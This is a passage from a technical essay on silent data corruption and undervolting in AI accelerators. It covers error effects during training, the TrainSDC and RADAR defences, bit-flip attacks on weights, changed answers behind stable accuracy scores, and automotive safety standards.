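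Errors in the V product and the feed-forward part made the loss jump, but later training mostly repaired the damage. Errors in the queries and keys hardly moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. Xia and colleagues explain that softmax limits the immediate effect of a wrong query or key. The model still learns from the wrong attention pattern, so the mistake becomes part of its weights.

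*ReaLM* found almost the reverse for finished models, where Q and K were among the safest places to accept errors. A designer therefore can't take a voltage that works for running a model and use it for training.

The effect of an error in a gradient depended more on the gradient's size than on which part of the model the gradient came from. BF16 stores the exponent of a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ as 107, or 0110 1011 in binary. The bit worth 16 is a zero, so flipping it makes the gradient 65,536 times larger.

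TrainSDC multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before computing gradients, which scales every gradient by the same factor. A gradient of 2⁻²⁰ becomes 2⁻⁵, and its stored exponent becomes 122, or 0111 1010 in binary. The bit worth 16 is now a one, so flipping it makes the gradient 65,536 times smaller, and the update loses one value. The system divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before it changes the weights. The method doesn't help with the top exponent bit, which is zero for every number below 2. But a flip there usually produces a value so large that ordinary checks should catch it.

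TrainSDC also computes the queries and keys twice and watches for unusual jumps in the hidden states. In a test on Llama 3.2-1B, Xia and colleagues corrupted ten values about once per training step, which raised perplexity by 4.04 when the model was unprotected. TrainSDC prevented this increase and made training take 1.65% longer. Most defective GPUs make errors much less often, so the unprotected result exaggerates the harm a single defect would do. It is more relevant to an undervolted accelerator, which would make errors at every step.

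Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, use a simpler method for models with up to 1.3 billion weights. They look for suspicious weight updates and repeat the latest training step when they find one.

### How accepted errors hide a defect

Accepting errors on purpose would make defective chips harder to find. Zheng and colleagues built a tool that gives two groups of GPUs the same data and compares their results bit by bit. Healthy GPUs produce identical results once the software fixes the order of every operation, so a single difference points to faulty hardware. Two undervolted accelerators would constantly produce different results, even if neither was defective.

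The training loss is not a reliable way to detect wrong values. When Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of the values in a model by 1% or 10%, the loss at first moved by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. In their tests, wrong values appeared well before the loss changed.

An operator could repeat a suspect chip's calculation at nominal voltage, where any remaining errors would come from a defect, but this would miss faults that appear only at low voltage. The operator could also look for chips that make more errors than their neighbours, but some defective chips rarely make errors. When Zheng and colleagues tested defective GPUs at ByteDance by repeating the calculation that had first exposed each fault, some GPUs got it wrong every time and others only once in 100 million attempts. Errors that rare would go unnoticed among those expected at low voltage.

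### When someone chooses the errors

Undervolted memories flip bits more or less at random, and networks tolerate this because most flips hit weights that matter little. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip can target the weights that matter more. Stutz and colleagues cite earlier work showing that software can flip selected bits in DRAM and that an attacker can cause errors by lowering a chip's voltage.

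Their 2021 paper compares random and chosen bit flips on CIFAR-10. Up to 320 chosen flips in the weights of an undefended network raised its test error above 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Random flips did far less damage. With clipping and random bit error training, the test error was only 6.4% when 1% of all bits were wrong. In a network with five million 8-bit weights, 1% is 400,000 bits, 1,250 times the 320 chosen flips.

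Part of the difference between random and deliberate flips comes from how errors add up. Suppose each flip changes a neuron's sum by the same amount *d*, upwards or downwards. With 320 random flips, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically moves by about √320 × *d*, or 18*d*. An attacker can choose 320 flips that all change the sum in the same direction, which moves it by 320*d*, and can also pick the weights that influence the answer most.

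Stutz and colleagues defend against this by clipping the weights and training the network on flips chosen to do the most damage instead of random ones. This lowered the error with up to 320 chosen flips to 26.22%, which is still several times the normal 5%. To their surprise, clipping and training on random flips also gave substantial protection, so a network prepared for low voltage is somewhat harder to attack. These results depend on the attacks they tried. An earlier defence based on one-bit weights failed soon after publication, when other researchers used a different version of the attack.

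Error-correcting codes help less against an attacker than against random errors, because an attacker may choose to flip several bits in the same word. Other defences check the weights while the network runs. RADAR, a 2021 design from Arizona State University, stores a short checksum for each group of weights and sets the whole group to zero if the checksum no longer matches.

This kind of check conflicts with undervolting the same memory. With 1% of bits wrong, nearly every group would fail its check, and the chip would have to either set most of its weights to zero or ignore the alarms. To use both, a designer would need to keep the most important bits at a safe voltage, as AMD's design does, and check only those.

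Any test with random errors, including the one in which a robot did no worse after 100 random bit flips in its weights, measures reliability and gives no evidence about security.

### The same score with different answers

Most of these designs allow an accuracy loss of around 1% or less. That loss is the share of answers that become wrong minus the share that become right, so many answers can change while accuracy barely falls. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly at full voltage. At low voltage, it gets 40 of those wrong but 35 others right. Its accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, although at least 75 answers have changed.

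Ma and colleagues measured this by comparing each model fine-tuned on a faulty server with the one from the healthy server. The table shows results for one faulty server and for a healthy server run with a different random seed.

| Model | MathQA accuracy | MathQA answers changed | OpenbookQA accuracy | OpenbookQA answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy server | 37.2% | – | 83.8% | – |
| Faulty server | 37.2% | 35% | 85.1% | 14% |
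| Healthy server, new seed | 38.8% | 57% | 86.3% | 19% |

On MathQA, a set of maths problems, a model trained on a faulty server scored within 0.03 points of one trained on a healthy server, but more than a third of its answers were different. Changing the random seed altered even more answers, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a sign of damage. The changes still matter to anyone who has already checked the original model's answers. For example, if a hospital approved a system after reviewing its output case by case, that review no longer covers the model in use. At low voltage, the answers could also change from one run to the next.

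The size of the test set also limits how small a loss anyone can detect. ThUnderVolt tested AlexNet on 1,536 images, and with 76% of them correct, chance alone gives an uncertainty of about 1.1 points, as large as the loss the designers allowed. Comparing both voltages on the same images only partly solves this problem, because a different set of images could contain more borderline cases, which accounted for nearly all the harm in Yamamoto and Matsuura's language-model tests.

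### Long answers and long tasks

Many benchmarks require only a single word or letter from a language model. If each generated token has a probability *q* of an error that ruins the rest of the text, an answer of *n* tokens fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. The same formula gave the global error rate of a large array.

| Output | Tokens | Failure rate if q is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Letter in a multiple-choice test | 1 | 0.01% |
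| Ordinary answer | 300 | 3% |
| Long task by an agent | 10,000 | 63% |

A multiple-choice test with a few thousand questions would almost certainly miss an effect of 0.01%. The formula probably overstates the danger, since reasoning models and agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes. It still suggests that an undervolted chip meant to run agents needs tests on long tasks. The error limits in the ageing study come from LAMBADA, where the model produces only one word, so they may be too loose for a model that writes several pages.

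### Safety-critical uses

Makers of cars, medical devices and industrial machines have to show that faults in the hardware won't cause harm. The main standard for cars, ISO 26262, sorts functions into four levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, with D for the most dangerous, such as steering and braking. For the upper three, it sets targets for random hardware failures:

| | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
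| Failures per hour that break a safety goal | below 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻⁸ |
| Share of hardware failures that can't cause this on their own | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Share of multiple-fault failures that don't stay hidden | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |

The standard counts a fault that can't lead to danger as safe, so in principle a manufacturer could argue that the network absorbs the errors. But if each of 65,536 MAC units makes one error in 100,000 cycles at 1 GHz, the chip makes about 2.4 trillion errors per hour. The ASIL D target would allow fewer than one in 10²⁰ of them to end in a dangerous failure. An assessor would probably also treat errors that follow from a deliberate choice of voltage as a design flaw rather than as random failures.

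Testing can't come close to showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour. By the usual statistical rule, if a system runs *n* times without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. A hundred perfect runs, the number per task in *CREATE*, would show only a rate below 3%. To show a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, a manufacturer would need 300 million hours of driving without a failure, or about 34,000 years.

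Engineers rely on analysis and fault injection, which Tung and colleagues describe as standard practice in automotive safety. They add that the results are only as good as the fault model, test inputs and hardware details used. For undervolted accelerators, most fault models still use random bit flips, which don't cover the hangs and clustered errors seen on real chips.

A safety-critical system could still use an undervolted network if another component catches its dangerous mistakes, much as the main processor does with checksums in *Shavette*.
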